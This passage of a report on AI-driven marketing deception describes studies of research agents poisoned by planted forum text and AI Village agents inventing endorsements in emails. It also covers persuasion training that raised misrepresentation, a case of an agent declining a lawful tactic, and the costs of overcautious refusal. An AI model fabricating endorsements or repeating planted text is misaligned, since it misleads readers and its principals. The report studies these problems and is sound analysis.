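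In July, Reddit said it was using language models to find coordinated campaigns that its older filters missed. It said it flagged about 25,000 suspicious posts a day and that users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter than a year earlier, according to TechCentral.ie's *Reddit deploys AI in fight against manipulation by bots* (2026). It was also removing nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026). These are Reddit's own figures, and they don't show how many suspicious posts it misses.

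Reddit also disputes that the tactic works as advertised. In AdExchanger's *AI SEO Has Brands Astroturfing Reddit; Outcomes Obsession Fuels Principal Media*, the company says there is "no guarantee" that Reddit content will reach language models and questions the legitimacy of vendors who suggest they can make this happen. Shanzila Ahmed of the marketing agency ReachLLM told TechCentral.ie that ChatGPT quickly quotes some of her agency's posts, while Reddit immediately removes others. Both companies have a commercial interest, but their statements are compatible, because a tactic can work often enough to sell without working reliably.

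### How little text it takes

The best evidence comes from a Cornell Tech paper, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested three open-source research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. They first looked for pages, such as Reddit threads, that kept turning up when the agents researched related questions. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting something fictitious, without posting anything on the real web.

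In one test, researchers added a sentence recommending an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to a search result from an Austin food forum. In its report, the agent then called the restaurant "highly recommended for those looking for authentic Mexican cuisine". When the search returned the altered page, 38–51% of reports mentioned the fictitious product or business, depending on the agent. Across all runs, including those in which the page never came up, 22–37% did.

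The short search result favored the attack because the original text was only about 25 words long, so the addition made up about a third of it. But when the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, 18–31% of all reports still mentioned the product. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements, 10% of reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

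These figures don't show how often the tactic succeeds against commercial chatbots. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and planted text may influence newer models less. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether moderators would have removed the text. A comment that influences one commercial system might never reach another, because they draw on different sources. When given the same 176 questions as the open-source agents, Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from sites where users write the content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research.

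Planted text is difficult to filter out. Zhang and colleagues tried software that looks for unnatural wording, but the planted passages were more fluent than ordinary users' posts, so the filter would have tended to discard the ordinary posts instead. Ignoring all user-written sites would stop the attack, and in one agent this lowered the average quality score of reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, the scoring may not have captured the value of first-hand experience.

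### Who is deceived when a machine reads first

A planted comment can deceive the person who reads a chatbot's answer, even though the chatbot itself, like a ranking system, arguably has no beliefs and so can't be deceived. If she reads that Sol Azteca is highly recommended, she will assume that some diners recommended it. An owner who planted the comment has misled her much as if he had given a newspaper a fake customer to interview, even though she never saw his words and he never knew who she was.

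The agents in the Cornell experiments often cited the altered page, so PYMNTS goes too far in arguing that this kind of promotion leaves no trace because the original post never appears in the answer. But a reader who follows the citation will find what looks like a diner's comment, which makes the recommendation seem better supported.

A real diner could have written the same restaurant recommendation as a marketer. Tingwei Zhang made this point to 404 Media, explaining that moderators can't forbid people to recommend restaurants just because a chatbot might repeat the recommendation. The recommendation is deceptive only when the writer hides a connection to the restaurant. Moderators have to guess whether there is one, but a marketer or its agent already has that information.

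Writing with chatbots in mind isn't deceptive in itself. A restaurant can describe its menu on its own website in the words people use when they ask for dinner suggestions. The Space Lab's *Reddit Is Fighting AI SEO Spam Before Every Recommendation Becomes an Ad* (2026) notes that Google treats attempts to manipulate AI answers as spam, but says companies can still openly answer questions and correct mistakes on Reddit.

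A comment that discloses the writer's interest can still mislead people if a chatbot shortens it. Suppose Sol Azteca's owner begins a comment with "I own this place" and praises the food three sentences later. A 25-word search result might include only the praise, and the chatbot might then present it as a customer's opinion. The FTC could consider the comment deceptive even if the owner didn't intend this. He can reduce the risk by putting the disclosure and the recommendation in one sentence short enough to fit in the search result, such as "I own Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin; come try our mole," which is 13 words. He could then ask a few chatbots where to eat in Austin and reword the comment if they describe him as a satisfied customer.

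## Whether an AI agent should hold a stricter line than a human marketer

The owner of Sol Azteca could have an AI agent handle his publicity, and it might write a hundred comments in the time he takes to write one. Those comments would have to meet the same legal standards as his own. It is less clear whether the agent should also refuse tactics that he could lawfully use himself.

On one view, an AI agent may do whatever the business owner it works for may lawfully do. The owner knows the business and bears the legal and reputational risk. If the agent refuses a lawful tactic, a software company that has never seen the business has overruled its owner. This view also treats the agent as a tool like a word processor, which nobody expects to reject a slightly misleading advertisement.

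Others think an agent should hold a stricter line than a person. One model may run thousands of campaigns at once, often can't verify what its principal tells it, and may drift towards whatever tactics get a response.

The two views agree about most of the worst tactics, because the law already bans invented customers and bought reviews. They disagree about tactics that mislead people but may be lawful, such as engagement pods, which the Consumer Review Rule probably doesn't cover. Tactics of uncertain legality are also a problem for the first view, because an agent that quietly takes a legal risk on the owner's behalf overrides his choice just as much as one that refuses.

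### Scale and verification

Suppose 1,000 firms consider the same borderline tactic. If each has its own marketer and 5% of marketers would use it, about 50 firms go ahead. If all 1,000 rely on one model with a 5% chance of approving the tactic for everyone, the expected number is still 50, but either all the firms go ahead or none do.

Deception doesn't become more common on average when many firms use the same AI model. A shared mistake may be harder to notice because no firm behaves differently, but the developer can correct it everywhere at once. Mistaken refusals are also shared, so if 1,000 firms use a model that wrongly rejects a harmless tactic, they all lose it. Scale is therefore a good reason to draw the line carefully, but a weaker reason to draw it strictly.

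A stronger argument for holding an agent to a stricter line is that it may be less able to verify what it writes. A marketer asked to write up praise from "Maria, a nurse" can ask to phone Maria, while an agent may have only the instruction. If the agent writes the testimonial anyway, it vouches for something it has no good reason to believe. But some agents can check more than a person could. An agent with access to the shop's records might confirm in seconds that Maria bought the bag, although not that she liked it.

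### Three hundred emails

An AI agent can drift into deception without anyone asking it to, as happened in the AI Village, a project in which models from several developers pursue open-ended goals together. The project's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published in November 2025, describes how one agent built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and agents running four Claude models pitched it to charities. They also pitched a daily puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained falsehoods. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

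One charity, Heifer International, replied separately to two agents and turned the tool down both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Later emails claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, and then that Heifer had adopted it. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although its own notes mentioned the refusal.

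In the puzzle game case, the agents had no refusal to misread, but they still embellished. Opus 4.1 claimed that many teachers already used the game in class. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials and engagement numbers.

AI Village found no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so. Philosophers who think deception requires intent might therefore hesitate to call the emails deceptive, but a charity that believed Heifer was using the tool would be misled whether or not the agent meant to lie.

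Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. The Claude agents typically sent five to ten emails about the game before their claims stopped matching the facts, so Gemini may have stopped before reaching that point. But GPT-5 also sent only seven and had already made up endorsements, so the difference between models may be real, though seven emails from each are too few to tell.

### Training a model on what sells

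Nobody retrained the AI Village's models on the replies they got, but in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when a model is trained to win over an audience. Two small, publicly downloadable models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote competing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who read two pitches, gave their thoughts and chose one.

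El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the first, the model learned to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. In the second, it also learned to predict what customers would say about both pitches. They repeated the experiment with election statements and social media posts, then used GPT-4o to check the results for misrepresentation and other harms. They had instructed the models to stay truthful.

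Eighteen of the 20 measures got worse after training. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The two exceptions were for disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.78% to 6.64% with the first method and 5.53% with the second. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.66% to 3.97% and 4.79%, respectively.

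The sales figures are less alarming in absolute terms. With the first method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. That is a relative increase of 57%, but only about five more pitches among the 1,024 test products, which could be chance. The same training hardly helped Qwen sell, since it won only 50.08% of contests against the untrained model.

The paper's abstract also makes the trade-off between success and honesty look neater than it was. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs, and the election figures come from different models. The table matches each gain with the harm from the same run. The gains are percentage points above the 50% that an evenly matched model would win, so they aren't increases in sales or votes.

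| Setting | Abstract | Results from the same training run |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% gain; 14.0% more misrepresentation | Llama, first method: 6.3 points; 5.7% more. Llama, second method: 5.9 points; 14.0% more |
| Elections | 4.9% gain; 22.3% more disinformation; 12.5% more populism | Llama, second method: 4.9 points; 26.2%; 8.5%. Qwen, first method: 2.4 points; 22.3%; 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% gain; 188.6% more disinformation; 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior | Qwen, second method: the same figures |

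El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions Llama wrote before and after training with the second method. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulated customers. But Llama's rate of misrepresentation had risen by only 0.32 percentage points, from 2.28% to 2.60%. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, nearly all of the trained model's advantage came from something else, such as livelier writing, which an honest agent could presumably have learned too.

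### Can training prevent the drift?

A more recent experiment found a much larger effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, 2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented claims more reliably than in an open-ended debate. A larger Qwen model played the juror, and the prosecutor earned reward for making the juror more confident of guilt.

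With a skeptical juror, the models invented about one claim per case at first and more than six after 100 rounds of training. They also invented more when they switched to persuading a buyer to view a house, which they had never trained to do. The researchers then showed the models some of the invented claims and asked whether they were true. As training went on, the models became worse at recognizing that the claims were false, and they made more mistakes when asked during the argument than when asked separately. Some of the fabrication was therefore probably error rather than deliberate deceit.

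Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Explaining which tactics were acceptable reduced the use of bad ones at first, by 6% in one model and 14% in the other, but the improvement faded as training continued. The models' reasoning sometimes showed that they knew a tactic was off limits, yet they used it anyway.
- Training the models to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at it, but they used about as many bad tactics as before.
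- Penalizing bad tactics cut them by more than half. However, the models' persuasiveness then improved by only about 27%, compared with 76% and 132% under training that rewarded persuasion alone. The starting prompts differed, so the comparison is rough.
- Adding honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini to the penalty worked best. Bad tactics fell by 72% and 61%, and persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%.

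These results suggest that a developer can reduce the drift but may have to accept a less persuasive model. They are also a reason not to rely on a model's ability to recognize deception, since a model that can spot a false claim may still make one.

### Do the results apply to current systems?

Experiments on small models can show that a reward pushes behavior in a certain direction, but not how often a commercial agent will deceive someone. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train much larger models and put more work into making them honest, and many marketing agents use a finished model without retraining it on clicks. The AI Village used commercial models, but they date from 2025, and a few weeks of emails can only show that such drift is possible.

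There is less evidence about this year's models, and most of it comes from related tasks. Wei and colleagues found that their best remedies gave small models a balance of persuasiveness and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Since the small models still used some bad tactics, the commercial ones probably did too, at least in this courtroom game. The researchers also cite a July 2026 test by Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 ran a simulated vending business and used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. Carson is most willing to excuse a false statement when someone is haggling with a supplier, so this test is weaker evidence about how the model would treat customers.

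Another experiment suggests that an agent could drift even if nobody retrains the model or rewards dishonesty. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned money for answers to arithmetic problems and paid for every unit of text they wrote, though they didn't know this payment rule. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a profitable agent's. After 25 rounds, accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, because the agents that were cheapest to run wrote little, and short answers were usually wrong.

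A firm could do something similar by testing 20 versions of its marketing agent's instructions and keeping those that got the most clicks. If careful versions wrote duller posts, the firm would gradually discard them without meaning to. The experiment doesn't show that honesty and clicks are linked in this way, but Pilgrim and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more work.

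None of these experiments measured how often human marketers in the same position would have deceived people. TruHeight's founders allegedly ran a network of fake customers for ordinary commercial reasons. So the evidence shows that agents need supervision, but not that they are less honest than the people they might replace.

### What developers allow

AI developers' contracts with their customers already settle part of the question. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective November 20, forbid customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people, and specifically prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also ban using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about whether it is genuine. The ban on deceiving "people" protects readers and shoppers as well as OpenAI's own users. The policies have no separate clause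 on fake engagement, so they forbid an engagement pod only if it counts as deceit or spam.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more specific. The current version is effective from November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It bans fake accounts that mislead people about who is speaking, how widely a view is held, or whether they are dealing with a human. It also bans spreading content through supposedly independent accounts to hide a common source, which fits Chaotic Good's fan pages well. Another clause prohibits placing content with a misrepresented origin in sources that AI systems draw on, as the marketers on r/Biohackers allegedly did.

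The clause on hidden sponsorship is less clear, because it covers content meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", and a shopper choosing a backpack may not count as a decision-maker. Anthropic separately forbids illegal uses, so an undisclosed payment that breaks consumer law would still violate the policy.

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (March 2026) gives examples of what agents may not do, including creating artificial engagement through likes or comments and managing multiple accounts to evade detection. This appears to forbid agents from running an engagement pod, even if US law allows it. The main policy also bans circumventing other platforms' terms, so the honest bot that warns cyclists about a recalled helmet would probably break Anthropic's rules as well as X's.

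These policies cover what customers may do. In a separate document about the model's own behavior, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be helpful to its principals while avoiding deceptive actions. Claude's principals, meaning those it works for, are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users. A journalist who receives a pitch is not a principal, but Claude still shouldn't deceive her.

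Anthropic says an AI needs a higher standard than a human. According to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Claude's position and influence make honesty "even more crucial" than it is for a human, because people need to be able to trust what increasingly capable AIs tell them. The constitution also tells Claude never to deceive someone into thinking they are talking with a person, according to thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, which would rule out an agent that poses as the founder when chatting with customers.

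Written standards don't guarantee honest behavior. The AI Village emails predate the January 2026 constitution, but the vending test of Opus 5 came six months after it.

### Who answers for an agent's posts

An AI agent can't pay a fine, so a person or company has to be responsible for what it does, and this is mostly the business that uses it. The FTC pursued TruHeight and its founders over comments that ChatGPT had written. The business can't easily plead ignorance, because that isn't a defense under section 465.2 of the Consumer Review Rule for a company that writes its own fake reviews. A company might argue that it didn't write what its agent invented unprompted, but a regulator would probably reply that the company chose the agent, gave it the goal and published the result.

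Toolmakers are harder to hold responsible, as the case of Rytr shows. Rytr sold an AI writing service with a feature for generating reviews. In 2024, the FTC alleged that the feature added specific details users had never supplied, so anyone who posted the results would be posting false reviews. One user had generated more than 83,000 reviews of moving and packing services, according to DLA Piper. The FTC also alleged that the feature had little or no legitimate use, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

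On December 22, 2025, the FTC cancelled the order on its own initiative. The White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation, and Chairman Ferguson had dissented from the original case. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons. It describes three situations in which a company may be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

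- It supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use on consumers.
- Its product or service is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC concluded that Rytr fit none of them. The complaint didn't allege that anyone had published a review written with the tool, and it accepted that a user could edit a draft into an honest one. The agency also rejected the claim that the service was unfair, because the complaint hadn't shown that consumers were likely to suffer substantial harm.

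The lack of evidence of publication seriously weakens the original case. Ferguson's broader argument, that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers, is less convincing because a pencil doesn't supply a false story about moving house. Still, the reversal doesn't protect businesses that post fake reviews. According to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, the agency said it would keep pursuing those who use AI to break the law.

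An autonomous marketing agent would be a harder case than Rytr. Rytr's customers asked for a review and decided what to do with it, while an agent may choose the tactic, write the testimonial and publish it before anyone checks it. Running such an agent as a service begins to resemble supplying deceptive marketing material. A service that provides its own pool of disguised accounts might count as inherently deceptive. And a vendor whose customers complain that their bots don't sound enough like real people has reason to know what those customers are doing. The Rytr decision doesn't rule out these three arguments, but it doesn't show that any would succeed.

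### The cost of refusing

After the outreach campaign, AI Village told its agents not to send any unsolicited emails. That was sensible for an experiment, but it also prevented emails like Gemini's seven truthful ones. A small business that adopted the same rule would lose an ordinary way of reaching journalists.

Overcautious agents would probably hurt small sellers most, because a large company could give a refused job to an employee. Suppose the potter's agent refuses to email her 2,000 past customers because 60 comments arriving on one day might look like artificial engagement. She loses 60 honest opinions. An agent that treated every pseudonym as a fake identity would also turn away Clara Moss, who really wore the boots. Principals may also respond to needless refusals by switching to a less careful tool, which would leave readers no better off.

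It makes sense for an agent to be stricter than many marketers about facts, but not about honest tactics. Most of the evidence of drift involves invented details, such as Heifer's endorsement, the enthusiastic teachers and the silicone watch case. An agent could therefore require a source for every customer, endorsement and number it mentions, and ask its principal when it can't find one. This would do little to limit honest promotion, because the AI Village's agents could still have told charities that they had built a free tool. The agent should remain free to offer gifts with proper disclosure, draft posts for a founder to approve and invite real customers to comment.

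Pods are the main exception, because the stricter rule takes away a tactic that may be lawful. The owner can fairly complain that the agent has put its developer's standards above his. But he can still join a pod himself, and the advertisers and readers it would mislead never agreed to that. An agent that declines should tell him so, since he might otherwise assume that the pod is running.

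## A procedure for checking a tactic before acting

An agent that declines to run a pod should be able to show its principal how it reached that decision. The seven steps below are one way to do this. They are original to this report, based on the views about hidden sponsorship, false identity and faked popularity, and untested.

*The TARES Test* (Baker and Martinson, 2001) gives advertisers and public relations staff five principles for judging their work: truthfulness, authenticity, respect, equity and social responsibility. Many of its questions are about the persuader's conscience, such as whether she believes in the product and would recommend it to people she loves. A human marketer can answer these, but it's hard to know how much to trust an AI agent's answers. The procedure here therefore starts with facts that someone else can check.

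### The seven steps

1. State the facts. Write down who speaks, who pays, who controls the account, how many people act independently, and which parts software does.
2. Write down what an ordinary reader would infer about each of these from the post as it will appear.
3. Name every mismatch. It is sponsorship if the reader would miss a tie to the seller, identity if she would be wrong about who is speaking or what that person has experienced, and consensus if she would overestimate how many people independently agree. The eight-case table has an example of each combination.
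4. Ask whether the truth would change the weight she gives the message. If it clearly wouldn't, ignore the mismatch.
5. Repair what remains, then go back to step 2.
6. Check local law and the platform's rules separately.
7. Proceed, change the tactic, ask the principal or decline, and record why.

The definition of the ordinary reader in step 2 is disputed. EU law judges many practices by their effect on the "average consumer". BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, calls for a new definition that reflects how vulnerable anyone can be online in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Dutch consumer regulator, the ACM, wants the law to recognize that consumers have "limited time and cognitive bandwidth", according to Conventus Law. An agent can avoid most of this dispute by picturing someone who scrolls quickly, since 59% of the people shown a label in the David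 Beckham experiment missed it.

Step 4 exempts harmless pretenses. Clara Moss's pen name counts as a mismatch in step 3, but her readers care about the boots and would trust her review just as much under her legal name.

Step 5 sends the agent back to step 2 because a repair can fix one mismatch and leave another. For example, FTC staff say that if a company runs a review website and falsely claims that the site is independent, it can't cure the claim by admitting ownership elsewhere on the site. It has to remove the claim. The agent should also look for an honest way to get the same result, which is the first question in Stein's *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, a short guide for counselors based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's work.

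Step 6 is separate because a tactic can be lawful and still deceive people. Honest tactics can also break the rules, as the bot that warns cyclists about a recalled helmet does. The agent needs to know where its readers are because, according to the FTC, US law applies to posts from abroad if their effect on US consumers is reasonably foreseeable. It also needs current information. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a bill, planned by the European Commission for the fourth quarter of 2026, that should cover influencer marketing.

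The record in step 7 lets the principal find the step that went wrong. It may also improve the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* quotes the philosopher David Luban's argument that officials are more likely to make policies that could withstand publicity if the policies will probably become public. Declining a tactic is sometimes right, but Anthropic warns Claude against treating an unhelpful response as automatically safe. An agent that declines a tactic should normally offer a version that fixes the problem.

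### A campaign for a budgeting app

Suppose a small company is about to launch a budgeting app. Its founder tells a marketing agent to get the app some attention and hands over a plan with five parts. The table shows the first three steps for each part.

| Tactic | Facts | What a reader would infer | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 gifted subscriptions | Creators get a free year, and the company hopes they will post | The creator chose the app and paid for it | Sponsorship |
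| 30 employees asked to post | Staff post text from the marketing department on their own accounts | Customers are describing their own savings | Sponsorship, and identity if the text isn't true of them |
| A pod of 50 founders | All 50 have agreed to like and praise one another's launches | 50 people tried the app and liked it | Consensus and sponsorship |
| 1,000 automated replies a day | Software finds posts about money and replies as the founder, and nobody checks | The founder read the post and thinks the app would help | Identity |
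| "Maya, a nurse" | The plan includes her photograph and a story about saving $4,000, but no customer record | A nurse used the app and saved $4,000 | Identity and sponsorship, if the company invented her |

All of these mismatches could change how much weight people give the messages, so each tactic needs a repair.

The gifts need the least work. The agent sends each creator a note saying that she needn't post, that criticism is fine, and that any post should include "Gifted by" and the app's name. "Thanks" and the app's name wouldn't be enough because, as FTC staff point out, people also thank companies for good products. The note should also say that the company won't use reviews to decide who gets a second free year. In the US, the Consumer Review Rule doesn't require these creators to disclose the gift, since FTC staff read the word "agents" in its section on insiders as excluding influencers.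 Hiding the gift could still violate the FTC Act, so the agent changes the note before proceeding.

The marketing department has written "This app finally got me out of credit card debt" for employees to post. That may be true of two people out of 30. The agent instead invites employees to describe the app in their own words, starting with "my company's new budgeting app". The hashtag "#employee" wouldn't be enough, because FTC staff think readers won't know whose employee the writer is. The agent also asks the founder whether managers will keep track of who posts. If they will, some staff will praise the app to please their boss, and readers won't know that from the words "my company's". Once the founder agrees that nobody will keep a list, the agent can proceed.

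A label can't fix the pod because likes don't allow a disclosure, and FTC staff advise advertisers not to encourage endorsements through features that don't allow one. If the launch post would normally get 30 likes, the other 49 founders bring it to 79, so 62% of the likes come from people who promised them in advance. The agent tells the founder it won't use the pod. It offers instead to send the other 49 a free trial and invite them to comment if they have something to say. It would ask those who comment to mention the trial and that they know the founder. They would owe nothing in return, so anyone who dislikes the app could ignore the message.

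The automated replies fail because there are too many for the founder to review. If he needs 90 seconds to read a question and check the draft answer, 1,000 replies a day would take him 25 hours, while 20 would take half an hour. The agent therefore declines the original plan and proposes two smaller ones. It would draft up to 20 replies a day for the founder to approve, each beginning "I make this app", and it would run a brand account, labeled as automated, that answers people who tag it. Some of those answers will barely count as promotion, since FTC staff think that someone who only supplies a link another user requested is probably not endorsing anything.

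When the agent asks about Maya, the founder explains that the marketing department made her up. Labeling her posts "Ad" and "AI-generated" would disclose the sponsorship, but when the agent returns to step 2, it finds that readers would still think a nurse saved $4,000, just as they would believe the invented cyclist's story. The agent has to remove the $4,000 and the nursing job, which is there only to make her more trustworthy. That leaves a character, labeled as an AI guide, who shows people how to set a budget. Anthropic lets businesses give Claude this kind of persona, such as "Aria from TechCorp", as long as it doesn't claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. If the founder wants a nurse's opinion, the agent can look for a nurse among the app's actual users.

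### Each post and the whole campaign

A disclosure in yesterday's post doesn't help a reader who sees only today's. FTC staff therefore advise including a disclosure in every ad that would need one "if that ad were viewed in isolation".

But readers also notice how many posts there are. Suppose that on launch day 120 creators, 20 employees and ten of the founder's acquaintances post about the app, all with proper disclosures, and ten customers post on their own initiative. The company prompted 150 of the 160 posts, or about 94%. Someone who scrolls past a dozen of them may conclude that the app is catching on, even though no single post is misleading.

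The agent should therefore run the steps again on the totals. In this case, it can let people choose when to post instead of asking them to post on launch day, and give the creators a shared hashtag that includes the word "gifted". The company shouldn't then advertise that "everyone is talking about" its app.

Average ratings can mislead people in the same way. Suppose the app has 100 ratings averaging 4.0 stars, and 60 creators with free subscriptions each give it five stars, raising the average to about 4.4. A company can put a notice beside the average on its own website, as FTC staff recommend, but it can't edit an app store's page, so the agent should ask the creators not to rate the app there.

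Checking the whole campaign is especially important when several agents share the work. One might send the gifts, another write to employees and a third answer questions, and each could truthfully report that its own part was fine. The coordinating agent, or a person, has to check the complete plan.

### When a fact is unknown

An agent will often lack one of the facts in step 1. It should check the records it can already use, such as the customer database, and ask the principal if the fact isn't there. The rest of the campaign can go ahead while it waits.

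An agent should try harder to verify a claim when a wrong guess would do more harm. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response for all of them. Suppose 1,000 companies ask an agent to post praise from "Maya, a nurse", and 900 of them have a real customer by that name. Always posting the praise would publish 100 invented customers, while always refusing would deny 900 companies a genuine testimonial. Asking each company for Maya's order number would take the honest ones a minute or two and expose many of the fakes.

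The principal's answer may be false. Anthropic accepts that people who give Claude false context take on part of the responsibility for any harm, but readers would still be misled. The agent should therefore watch for signs that something is wrong. FTC staff don't expect companies to investigate every review, but they expect them to notice reviews that mention the wrong product or appear too soon after a purchase to reflect real use. If a creator receives her subscription at nine and reports by noon that it has saved her $300, the agent should ask how before reposting her review.

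Sometimes the agent can revise the promotion so that it doesn't depend on the missing fact. If the agent can't find out whether a reviewer paid for her subscription, it can drop her quote and describe the feature she liked in the company's own name. If no revision would avoid the missing fact, and that fact would change the verdict, the agent should leave the tactic out and record what it couldn't establish.

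### Three simpler methods

Seven steps are a lot of work for an agent that may post many times a day, so a principal might reasonably prefer a simpler procedure.

The quickest check is to compare the tactic against a list of banned ones. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. It thinks rules make the most sense when mistakes would be severe or when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough. The AI Village emails, which turned a charity's refusal into an endorsement, suggest that the second condition sometimes holds for marketing agents.

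But lists miss tactics that the people writing them didn't think of. Suppose the budgeting app's website has 500 genuine reviews, 300 of them with five stars, and shows all the five-star reviews first. A visitor who reads the first 20 will see only praise and overestimate how many customers are happy, so under the seven steps this is a consensus mismatch. FTC staff say the Consumer Review Rule doesn't cover it, although it could violate the FTC Act. Legislators can lengthen a list, and the DSA Observatory wants the EU to add manipulative and addictive design to its blacklist, but marketers can usually invent tactics faster than legislators can ban them. A short list works better as a first filter that immediately rejects invented customers and bought likes and leaves other tactics for the full procedure.

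A marketer can also ask whether the tactic would still work if the audience knew about it. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for political principles in 1795, arguing that a principle is unjust if announcing it would defeat the purpose of acting on it. TruHeight's bots and the invented Maya fail this test because they persuade people only while nobody recognizes what they are.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a principle can pass Kant's test and still be unjust. A ruler too powerful to resist can announce an oppressive policy and still carry it out. Similarly, a creator might hide that a subscription was a gift, even though devoted followers would have signed up if they had known. The large meta-analysis of sponsorship disclosure found no clear effect of labels on intentions to buy, so many hidden gifts would probably pass the test. The seven steps would still flag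 the gift, because step 4 is to ask how much weight followers give the praise, and followers who knew about the gift might trust the praise less even if they still subscribed.

An honest tactic can also fail the test. The encyclopedia's example is a police raid on the mafia, which would be useless if the police announced the date. Suppose the budgeting app emails a 20% discount to anyone who leaves the sign-up page and doesn't return for two days. If everyone knew, they would all wait two days, and the company would have to stop offering the discount. But the email deceives nobody, because it comes from the company and the discount is real.

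A better question, from Baker and Martinson's checklist, is whether people would feel deceived if they later learned the whole truth. Many followers would feel deceived about a hidden gift, but few customers would about a discount. But the question doesn't show the agent how to fix a tactic, and the agent has to guess at feelings instead of comparing facts with inferences.

The remaining method is to have a person approve everything. A person may know things that the agent doesn't, such as whether Maya exists, and can take responsibility for the decision. But people approved many of the deceptive campaigns described so far. Sony and Deutsch LA, for example, urged employees to tweet about a new games console with the hashtag "#gamechanger" and didn't tell them to disclose their jobs, according to *How FTC Rules Affect Employee Generated Marketing*. A manager who saw nothing wrong with that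 plan would have approved each tweet too. Approval also takes time, so a founder with 1,000 replies to approve each day would soon stop reading them. He would help more by answering the agent's factual questions and reviewing the campaign as a whole.

### A case the procedure gets wrong

Suppose that six months after the launch, one of the 200 creators writes, "Gifted by the app's maker. I paid off $9,000 of debt in six months with it." She is a real person, she did pay off the debt, she discloses the gift, and nobody asked her to praise the app. Under the procedure, there is no mismatch, so the company may use her post in an advertisement.

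But if the typical user pays off $600 in that time, the advertisement is misleading. FTC staff say that people usually take a specific result as a sign of what they can expect, and that adding "Results not typical" doesn't change this. The company needs either proof that $9,000 is typical or a clear statement of what users generally achieve.

The procedure misses the problem because readers are wrong only about the app, not about who is speaking, who paid or how many people agree. Baker and Martinson describe a similar case, in which a carmaker compared its car's quietness to a glider's without mentioning that gliders are noisy in flight. The advertisement would also pass all seven steps, but it fails their test of whether people would feel deceived on learning the truth.

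An agent could catch both cases by also comparing, in steps 1 and 2, what the product does with what readers will expect. It would then need evidence about results. If the company hasn't measured what typical users achieve, the agent should leave the $9,000 out of its advertisements.

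## How accurately such a check can be made

The seven steps are only as reliable as the agent's answers to them, and there is little direct evidence of how reliable those answers are. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people and software tried to pick out undisclosed advertisements or organized campaigns among ordinary posts.

### Whether people agree

For *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) had four people label Instagram posts as sponsored or not. All four labeled the same 50 posts and were unanimous on only 52% of them. In *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram*, 15 law and technology students labeled 100 posts and were unanimous on 58%. The students agreed more than this small difference suggests, because a single dissenter among 15 prevents unanimity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when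 it is perfect, was 0.53 for the four people and 0.74 for the students.

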